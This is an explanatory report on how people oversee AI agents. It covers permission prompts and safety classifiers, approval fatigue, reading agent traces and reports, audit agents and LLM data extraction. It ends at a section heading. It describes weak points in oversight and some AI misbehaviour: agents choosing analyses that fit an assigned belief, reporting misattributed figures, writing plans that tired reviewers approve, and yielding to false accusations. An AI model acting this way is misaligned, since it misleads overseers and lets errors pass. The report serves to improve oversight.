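Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

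The experiment provides much less evidence about errors in data. A prompt to run `merge.py` looks harmless, and is harmless in the sense the experiment tested, even if the script contains the inner join that drops 400 complaints. Neither the tester nor the classifier had to judge whether a merge kept the right rows, so the office learns nothing about whether the resulting table is correct when this classifier approves a command.

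Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code. Offices often don't keep earlier versions of their spreadsheets. If the only copy of a branch's complaints is in that folder, the agent could edit it without any check.

### Approval rates for prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex and read plans more carefully. That is plausible, and the experiment supports the claim about prompts.

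Neither figure is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the prompts or plans were bad. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A user who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a user who refuses 30 safe prompts and approves all the harmful ones. The experiment could measure detection because the vendor knew which command was dangerous.

A rejected plan needn't contain an error either. When the animal-tracking curators asked for half an hour of tolerance in the agent's thinning rule, they were stating a preference about a reasonable proposal. People may push back on plans more often than on lines of shell code because a plan describes their own project in ordinary language, so they are more likely to have an opinion about it.

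Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, including one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. An office that relies on prompts should check whether its employees still see them.

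### Long sessions

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so they are overrepresented late in sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random.

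Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. Shorter sessions alone would therefore not prevent most failures. Perhaps these testers didn't understand the command, didn't expect danger or didn't care what happened in a test environment.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose an agent runs 100 sessions of 300 actions each, and three actions in each session, at random points, are harmful. If the agent asks about every action, and people refuse 17% of harmful ones during the first 50 prompts of each session and 5% after that, they stop about 21 of the 300 harmful actions. If the agent asks only about the 30 riskiest actions in each session,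 and these include two of the three harmful ones, people stop 34 harmful actions and the other 266 still go ahead.

Psychologists have studied a similar decline since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. In his later experiments, people watched for rare signals, such as a double step by the pointer of a clock-like device. Detection declined clearly after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

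Unlike the signals in Mackworth's experiments, permission prompts stay on the screen until someone answers, so a user who misses the danger has usually had time to see it. Even so, his results support scheduling breaks in an office, and they offer little reason to expect much from a notice telling employees to read carefully.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. People may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, become less willing to report one, or stop looking for a while. False alarms help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic's testers had only become more reluctant to refuse commands, they would also have refused fewer safe ones as the session went on. Anthropic doesn't report those refusals, so its data can't show which explanation is correct.

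### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people give up the search sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is that they demand more evidence before saying that a target is there.

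*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies tended to find larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average across these comparisons.

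The effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Users of an agent may get similar feedback. After approving a few hundred commands without seeing anything go wrong, they have good reason to think the next one is safe too. But a command that silently removed some rows would reassure them just as much, because they wouldn't see the error.

Telling reviewers that they are doing badly helps only partly. Kunar and colleagues had untrained people look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about twice as many cancers as most people. Those participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Reviewers of an agent's commands who got similar feedback would probably refuse more safe commands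 as well as more dangerous ones.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to look for a letter T that was present in 10% of 250 displays. People found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a known T and gave feedback on those. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so practice at catching bad deletions might do little to help a reviewer catch bad exports. The paper also lists other remedies that had failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering.

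People sometimes miss a rare target because they respond too hastily. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. A permission system could hold an approved deletion for a minute so that the user can cancel it, but this helps only if the user realises the mistake. All these experiments used pictures or simple symbols. Reading a command is a different task, so the effects may not be the same size.

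### Whether overseeing an agent erodes skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that today's agents tire reviewers and also cause them to forget how to do the work, a position they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A break may relieve the tiredness, but it won't restore the forgotten skills.

The argument is that someone who uses an agent to get a job done also has to supervise it, but the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user begins to approve them by habit. The agent also does the tasks that used to keep the user's skills in practice. This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

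Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train models on them, the models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. They present this as a risk and cite no case of it happening with permission prompts.

Staff in the complaints office could lose the skills they need to check the agent's work. An employee who merges the branch files by hand every month learns that one branch writes the month first in dates and that anonymous complaints have no customer number. After a year of approving the agent's merges, they may have forgotten this, and a new colleague may never have learned it. Neither would then know what to look for in the finished table.

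The evidence that this happens to people who oversee agents is thin:

- An observational study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, reported a risk of deskilling after exposure to AI. It concerned people who used AI to help them find abnormalities, and an observational study can't rule out other changes over the same period.
- In a study of essay writing, people who used an LLM had weaker connectivity between brain regions. This doesn't measure how well they could check an essay, let alone a table.
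- Experienced developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. This shows weak checking, but they may have been just as capable of careful checking as before.
- Some users have written that supervising agents is dull and that their attention drifts. These accounts are believable, but they come from people who chose to write about the problem.

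Mitchell and colleagues also draw on *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026), which followed cancer specialists using AI for a year and describes early gains that hid an erosion of expertise. This study is closer to the claim because it followed people at work over time, but the specialists weren't approving an agent's commands.

None of this work tested people's unaided skill before and after months of approving an agent's actions. Anthropic's figure fell from 17% to 5% within single sessions, so it doesn't show what happens over months. The evidence supports the claim that people often oversee agents badly, and it makes skill loss from handing over work a reasonable worry, but it doesn't yet show that overseeing itself causes that loss. An office could learn more by giving the same raw files, with known errors, to employees who have worked with the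 agent for six months and to similar employees who have kept working by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first argument is persuasive, but the second is less so because people could respond to better agents by approving fewer steps and examining results more carefully.

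Their proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, grouping related actions into one review and regular practice without AI. They haven't tested these as a package, but practice is worth trying because it also lets the office check the agent's work. If an employee cleans one branch's file by hand each month without looking at the agent's version, the office can compare the two and look into every difference.

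### Fewer prompts with more information

An approval prompt is worth a person's attention when the answer depends on something only that person knows. For a deletion in the complaints folder, the agent's software could list the matching files, count their rows and state whether a backup exists. For an export, it could name the people who will be able to open the file. The employee would then judge whether the office can do without 9,000 complaints, which is easier than working out which files an asterisk in a command matches. None of these studies compared such a prompt with a bare command, so the office should try both on a few staged requests.

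Standing rules can replace many of the remaining prompts. In auto mode, for example, an organisation can list actions that the classifier should never approve, and anyone who wants to take one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A rule that lets the agent delete temporary files becomes unsafe if someone saves the only copy of a branch's complaints in the temporary folder.

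Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But he points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Besides keeping the original files read-only, the complaints office could give the agent no way to send anything outside. An employee would then open each file before exporting it.

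## Judging an agent's report, code or account of its steps

An employee who opens the complaints table before exporting it would need about 139 hours to read all 100,000 rows at five seconds each. Most people will instead read what the agent wrote about its work. This might be a short final report, the script it ran, or a trace, which is an account of its steps, often with its reasons and screenshots. Reading these can reveal a wrong rule faster than reading the rows.

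But an agent can describe its work truthfully and still leave out what the reviewer needs to know. Suppose it accurately reports that it joined the customer details by customer number and removed rows with invalid dates. The employee will discover the 400 missing complaints only if they remember that some complaints have no customer number and ask what happened to them. Assumptions are just as hard to spot, because an agent that never considered that a branch might write the month first has no reason to mention that it read every date as day first.

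Researchers have mostly studied agents' descriptions of their work in related tasks, such as web research and statistical analysis, rather than in data cleaning. Reviewers in those tasks are in much the same position, because they have to judge a result from an agent's account of how it got there.

### Errors that survive a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for a user and displays its plan, every action, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

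In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website in a file. Five of the ten completed attempts produced a wrong list. In most of these, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. Someone reading only the list couldn't tell that recipes were missing.

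Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

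Some people noticed a warning sign and carried on anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it. Another saw that the list contained only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. It may well be enough for choosing dinner, but leaving out a sixth of the records is a more serious problem in a dataset.

### A clearer layout with the same number of missed errors

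The participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter designs in a second study. "Flowchart" showed the agent's main steps as a diagram. "Citation" gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. "Specification" listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged finished answers.

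| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the complaints office, "merge, clean, label" is also a reasonable process, but its flowchart would look the same whether or not the merge dropped 400 rows.

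The third study tested a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

The results are in Hedges' g, the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues used to compare people with and without AI. For two groups with averages M₁ and M₂, sizes n₁ and n₂ and a pooled standard deviation of s, the formula is

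g = (M₁ − M₂)/s × (1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Participants who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 on average with the new interface and 3.64 with the standard trace. The difference of 1.18 points is 0.88 standard deviations, or 0.85 after correcting for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect sizes for accuracy and overall time are based on a paired version of this measure.

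| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers whether they used the standard trace or the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the standard trace. Participants who missed an error were also more confident that nothing was wrong when they used the new interface.

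With only 12 people, all of these estimates are uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance. The extra confidence does have a plausible explanation. The researchers had placed the ticks by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the participant saw a green tick. That could make the agent's claim more convincing without adding any evidence. An office that wants a checklist should have software fill it in from the data, for example by ticking "no rows lost" only after comparing the row counts.

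The list of assumptions seems more promising. Participants in the second study praised it, and two used it to find errors. A report stating that the agent read all dates as day first and kept only complaints with a customer number would remind an employee of two things they already know about the branches. However, the researchers also wrote these lists by hand. A working system would have to identify its own assumptions, including the most dangerous ones, which nobody thought to question.

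### Explanations for people who don't read code

Subject knowledge might make up for a lack of technical skill. A complaints officer who can't read a script may still notice that its logic makes no sense for complaints. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested this idea with marketing and sales workers who had no professional programming or data science experience.

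In the first survey, ten participants assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. They saw a written explanation of each analysis but not the code. The researchers had corrected the explanations where necessary to match the code, whereas a real agent's explanation may not match its code. Each task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate each analysis's methods in their own words, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

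They still missed serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge:

- When the AI looked for reasons for sudden peaks in sales, it ignored holidays. Most participants didn't object, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing.
- When the AI looked for the best level of spending, it considered only levels the company had tried before. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more than its previous maximum.
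- When the AI added variables to help predict sales, nobody named any that it should have added but hadn't.

Participants were better at noticing faulty logic than omissions. They also raised some invalid objections, such as that the AI should have used more data for testing than for training, so an agent that followed every comment would have made some analyses worse.

A second survey with 18 people tested a layout that divided the explanation into numbered steps. It clearly helped people notice one flaw, which was that the AI tested only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. Eight of nine people noticed this with the numbered steps, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs in the first survey. When the explanation also listed two alternatives for every step, only four of nine noticed. The extra text may have made an obvious mistake harder to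 see, though with groups this small the difference could also be due to chance.

On four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, although the flaws they found had little to do with the alternatives. On three other tasks, they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives that aren't too technical may prompt people to think harder.

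Several participants wanted charts and concrete results instead of statistical terms. For the complaints table, the agent could show ten dates from each branch before and after conversion, and a chart of complaints per week. An officer who knows that complaints always rise after Christmas would probably notice a flat line in January sooner than a faulty date rule in a written paragraph.

### Limits that never reach the report

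Sometimes the missing data isn't visible to the agent either. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a digitised archive of 17,807 documents, used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When the agent searched for documents from 1920, the search tool returned 20 results under the words "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 from that year. The tool was limited to 20 results, but its output didn't mention this.

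Another tool searched inside a document but read only the first million characters of each field. When it found nothing, it still reported that it had searched the full text. In one transcript, the search term first appeared at character 1,000,072, so the agent, relying on that report, would have told the user that the term wasn't there.

If a tool's output is wrong and the agent repeats it accurately, a reviewer who compares the two will find that they match. In the complaints office, for example, the program that reads the branch files might stop after 10,000 rows but return a message that the file had loaded. The agent's trace and report would both contain the mistake, so checking the report against the trace would not reveal it.

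Jeffries measured the effect by giving three AI models the same search results in either the original wording or a complete version. The complete version reduced the share of answers with an unsupported claim from 100% to 8% for unstated search limits, and from 62% to 0% for capped lists. The complete version also told the models how to handle the limits, so stating the limits alone might have helped less. The models had to answer from a single tool output, whereas a working agent could have searched again.

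He then wrote 30 false answers and had three AI verifiers compare each with the tool output. All three accepted every answer with the original wording and rejected every answer with the complete wording. In a further test, verifiers judged 46 false answers that models had written. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted these answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
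|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers a better question did not help unless they also had the facts, which were much less useful with the wrong question. These verifiers were AI models, but a person who has only the same text is no better placed unless they know something relevant from elsewhere. For example, an archivist would doubt that only 20 documents survive from 1920, and a branch manager who receives 300 complaints a week would doubt a total of 10,000 for the year.

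Clearer wording doesn't always prevent mix-ups between identifiers. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately. Even after the labels distinguished the two, 94% of answers presented either the document number or an identifier from the archive link as a scan number. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for other items, so anyone who looked one up as a scan would almost always have found the wrong scan rather than an error. Complaint numbers and customer numbers could get mixed up in the same way, so software should reject one where it expects the other.

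To find similar faults, Jeffries asked coding agents to check whether each tool's output to the model accurately described what the tool had done. The agents rediscovered the known faults that were still present and reported twelve more. An office can also test a tool by hand by giving it a file with a known number of rows and checking whether the output accounts for all of them.

### Finding the number in the files

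Careful reviewers often check whether a figure in a report appears in the agent's files. If it does, they conclude that the agent didn't make it up. They are usually right, but the figure may still be wrong.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers that AI agents had written for a public benchmark, along with the files the agents had produced. Human annotators traced 211 reported results from 18 papers and found no proper support for 53 of them. Six of the 53 had no source in the files. The other 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, such as a different experiment, run or measure. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that such misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported results.

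One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but in the files that value was a standard deviation from a different run. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the matching entry was the duration of a step in seconds. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% of the unsupported results in one sample and 95% in another.

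This mistake is easy to make in data curation, because an agent may run the same script several times. Suppose it reports that 12% of complaints concern billing. That figure appears in a file from its first run, but the final table, which includes late data from two branches, gives 15%. An employee who searches the folder for "12%" will find the old file and wrongly take the figure as confirmed.

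Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also considers what a number describes:

1. It takes a number from the paper with the words around it, or with its row, column and caption if it is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how well each entry's label and file name match the words in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 instead of 0.4583.
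5. It certifies the number only if the best score is high enough and beats the scores of all the altered numbers.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words that identify the entry, the score is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator lowers the score of long labels that overlap with almost anything. The altered numbers help detect coincidental matches, since a file full of similar values will contain a plausible match for nearly any number.

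The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and annotators had traced 78 of those to the right source. Most of the results it didn't certify were also fine, so an office should have a person review them rather than treat them as errors. An LLM given the same evidence as the annotators accepted far more of the properly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. In the part of the sample kept for this comparison, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were properly sourced.

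An office can avoid much of this work by having a script insert the figures into the report and link each one to the dataset version and calculation behind it, both of which are already in the provenance record. The reviewer still has to judge whether each calculation is the right one.

### Giving the reviewer an AI assistant

Following links through months of logs is slow, and an AI assistant might do it faster. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs long research projects and saves every query, result and version of its code. A separate "audit agent" searches these records and answers a scientist's questions about them. Reviewers received a version of it that could read the records but not change them or rerun an analysis.

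To test whether this helps, they took an AI-written paper about one of the agent's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the work. They left out errors that would have been very easy or nearly impossible to find in the time allowed. Eight participants, randomly assigned to two groups, had an hour to review the paper as they would for a conference.

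| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people without the audit agent found one inserted error between them, even though they had the paper and its code, which is more than many reviewers get. People who used the audit agent did much better, but still found only about a tenth of the errors.

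The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the audit agent's design, because the comparison group wasn't allowed to use AI tools and didn't have the project's records. Reviewers with an ordinary coding assistant and the same records might have done nearly as well. With four people in each group, one unusually skilled reviewer could also greatly affect the average.

An audit agent can itself be wrong. In one session, the agent claimed to have found a numerical error, but withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper and the agent recognised that it had confused two quantities. A reviewer who knew less, or who didn't take the trouble to object, might have reported the false error, and an office might then have "corrected" a figure that was right. An agent's retraction also doesn't reliably show that its claim was wrong, since agents sometimes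 give way to false accusations.

Of the 33 problems that the assisted group reported, 19 matched no inserted error. Some of these may have been real faults in the original paper and others false alarms, but Queen and colleagues don't report how many there were of each. The study therefore gives no overcorrection rate for reviewers who use an audit agent.

Errors that the auditor misses are harder to deal with because the reviewer has nothing to object to. In a separate test, automated auditors read 50 claims, half of which the researchers had altered. The best auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 when it had DiscoveryAgent's records, but only 0.268 when it had just the report. Its performance also depended on how well the records were organised. In another agent's disorganised files, all three auditors failed to notice that a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model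 had been deleted.

For the complaints table, an employee could usefully ask an audit agent which step removed the most rows, because the employee can confirm the answer in a minute from the script and row counts it cites. "Is the table correct?" would be a poor question because they would have to take the answer on trust.

### When experts disagree about sound analysis

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gives reason to doubt how much an office can rely on approval of an agent's analysis by one expert, such as a statistician.

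Researchers gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. Some agents, for instance, believed that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and others that it doesn't. The researchers instructed all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and didn't ask any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The reported results tended to agree with the assigned belief, even after the researchers had shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection with welfare attitudes.

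Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of these analyses, covering both sides of four questions. Three of them rated each analysis from a structured summary of its data, variables and methods, without knowing that an agent had produced it. They decided whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 analyses, including some with opposing conclusions.

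The reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. Their average agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If pₐ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and π is the average share that they pass, then for a yes-or-no verdict

AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Miao and colleagues chose AC1 over the better-known Cohen's kappa because kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is much more common than the others. For example, if two reviewers each pass 95% of analyses and agree on 92% of all analyses, their kappa is only 0.16.

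That is a fair reason, but these reviewers didn't agree often by any measure. They passed 69% of the analyses on average, which together with the AC1 implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two people who each passed 69% at random would agree about 57% of the time, so kappa would be roughly 0.07. If one reviewer rejected an analysis, a second would pass it about 65% of the time.

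The reviewers might have agreed more if they had seen the code and the data, because readers of a short summary can make different guesses about what the analyst did. But more detail about the chosen analysis wouldn't have revealed the other 99 models the agent fitted and didn't report. Several of those may have been just as defensible and given the opposite result.

One remedy is to compare the reported result with those of alternative analyses. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed an AI review, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. They define a result's m-value as twice the share of analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction, so an m-value of 0.04 means that 2% of the analyses are. The set of analyses cost about $100 to produce, and its results depend on the agents and instructions used. An ordinary m-value therefore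 doesn't make a result true, but a very small one is a good reason to ask how the analyst arrived at it.

The complaints office could similarly count complaints by the date of the event or the date of filing, and merge repeated complaints from one customer or count each of them. If a manager tells the agent that the new delivery service has reduced complaints and asks for a chart, the agent may choose the combination that shows a fall. A statistician who reviews that chart might find nothing wrong with it.

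The office should therefore decide on the date and how to treat repeats before anyone sees the totals, and log every version the agent tried. It should also tell the statistician what the signature covers. Two competent people should usually agree on whether the script follows the agreed rules. If they disagree about whether the rules are sound, the office learns more from their separate reasons than from a single approval, and it can publish both counts.

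## Human verification of data extracted for research

A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet set criteria on one question, such as whether a drug relieves migraine. In a step called data extraction, researchers fill in the same form for each study, recording facts such as the number of participants, the dose, the length of follow-up and the results. A review needs thousands of these facts. A meta-analysis may then pool the results into a single estimate, which can end up in a medical guideline. Researchers can usually settle a fact such as how many patients a trial enrolled by opening the paper, whereas experts may disagree about whether an analysis is sound.

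Human checking should work well for data extracted for research. The reviewer can compare the table with the paper, a protocol defines the fields in advance, and the people involved usually know the subject. They are also used to checking each other's work. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) explains that Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Teams with less time may have one person extract the data and another verify it. An LLM can replace the first person without changing the rest of the process.

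### A comparison inside six live reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested this arrangement in six systematic reviews that were already under way. The reviews supplied 63 studies and 9,341 data elements, each a single item such as a dose or a mean age. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2023 and 2024. Gartlehner (2024) described the design in a talk, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*:

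1. The review team chose the data elements.
2. One team worked without AI. One person extracted the data, and a second checked that they were complete and accurate.
3. Another team wrote prompts, had Claude extract the same data, and had a person check its output in the same way.
4. Adjudicators compared the two tables without knowing which team had produced which. Where the tables differed, they went back to the papers, decided who was wrong and rated how serious the error was.

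| | People alone | Claude with human verification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of the available values extracted correctly) | 86.5% | 89.4% |
| Major errors | 2.7% | 2.5% |

In an average study, which had 148 data elements, the team with Claude got about 13 wrong and the other team about 16. The difference in major errors, which are those that could lead to false conclusions, is small enough to be due to chance. The team with Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

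An earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that an LLM can improve accuracy. The published version says only that AI assistance may offer a viable and more efficient alternative, which fits the evidence better. The confidence intervals for accuracy don't overlap, but they are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent. Elements from one study share a paper, an extractor and a verifier, so the real uncertainty is larger. The two teams were also made up of different people, and one team may have been more careful.

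The topic of the review seems to have affected error rates more than the use of Claude did. In interim results from two of the reviews, people working alone got 6.5% of the data wrong in one and 15.4% in the other, compared with 5.5% and 13.6% for people working with Claude. In the harder review, the team with Claude made slightly more major errors than the team without it.

### How much the verifiers contributed

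These results compare two whole workflows, so they don't give the verifiers' detection rate. A final table with 9% of its data wrong could come from a model that got 10% wrong and a verifier who caught 10% of the errors, or from a model that got 30% wrong and a verifier who caught 70% of them. To measure the detection rate, researchers would have to score Claude's table before and after the verifier checked it.

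A small earlier test, which Gartlehner also described in the talk, measured the accuracy of a model alone. Claude 2, from 2023, was right on 96.3% of 160 items from ten trial reports. This is higher than the accuracy of the verified data in the live reviews, but it doesn't show that the verifiers made the data less accurate, because the ten papers were well-written reports of drug trials and the researchers had refined the prompts in a controlled setting.

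Both workflows probably look more accurate in the main study than they were. The two tables agreed on 77.2% of the elements, and the adjudicators consulted the papers only where the tables differed. If both teams overlooked the same side effect, the omission counted as agreement. The 2026 protocol describes a similar comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and people on 100 trials, which will also leave the agreed items unchecked. Checking a random sample of those items against the papers would show how many errors the two teams share.

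### Why missing data are hard to verify

Missed items were the most common error in both of Gartlehner and colleagues' workflows. For example, if the model lists a trial's results after 4 and 12 weeks but omits the 26-week results in a supplement, the verifier can confirm every listed number and may still miss the omission, because nothing in the table indicates that 26-week results exist.

A verifier can check a field marked "not reported", but this takes much longer than confirming a number, because the verifier has to search the whole paper and its supplements instead of finding the number on one page. Many extraction systems show a supporting quotation beside each value, which makes values faster to check but doesn't help with fields marked "not reported".

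Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give figures that show how much this matters. Their system, *EviSearch*, uses the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, from 2026, to extract 133 items from each report of a prostate cancer trial. Two agents work separately, a third reconciles their answers, and a verifier reads the cited page and forms its own answer before comparing. A person then reviews the fields where the first two agents disagree or the verifier can't confirm the value. Without a person, the system scored 91.7%, so it lost 8.3 points. The published averages imply that it lost them in these places:

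| Fields | Share of all fields | Share of the lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Agents disagreed, or the verifier couldn't confirm the value | 15.6% | 42% |
| Both agents left the field empty | 47.8% | 34% |
| All others | 36.6% | 24% |

Reviewing only the first group would raise the score to 95.2%. Also reviewing the empty fields would raise it to 98.0%, but the reviewer would have to check about 84 fields per paper instead of 21. Even then, errors would remain in values that both agents had given and the verifier had confirmed.

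Ahuja and colleagues assume that the reviewer fixes every error in the fields they see. If the reviewer instead catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct values, as in the complaints example, reviewing the first group would raise the score to about 94.3%. The same reviewer would probably catch fewer errors among the empty fields, because they would have to find something the agents had overlooked.

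A reviewer could spot the omissions more easily by spending a few minutes listing the trial's treatment groups, outcomes and time points from the paper before opening the extracted table. They would then check that the table has a row for each combination. Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) built a similar step into *EviStreams*, an extraction system for medical reviews. The software first extracts the names that identify each row, such as a drug and its dose, and then fills in the rows one at a time. A person could check those names against the paper before the software fills in the rows.

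### Accuracy before and after human checking

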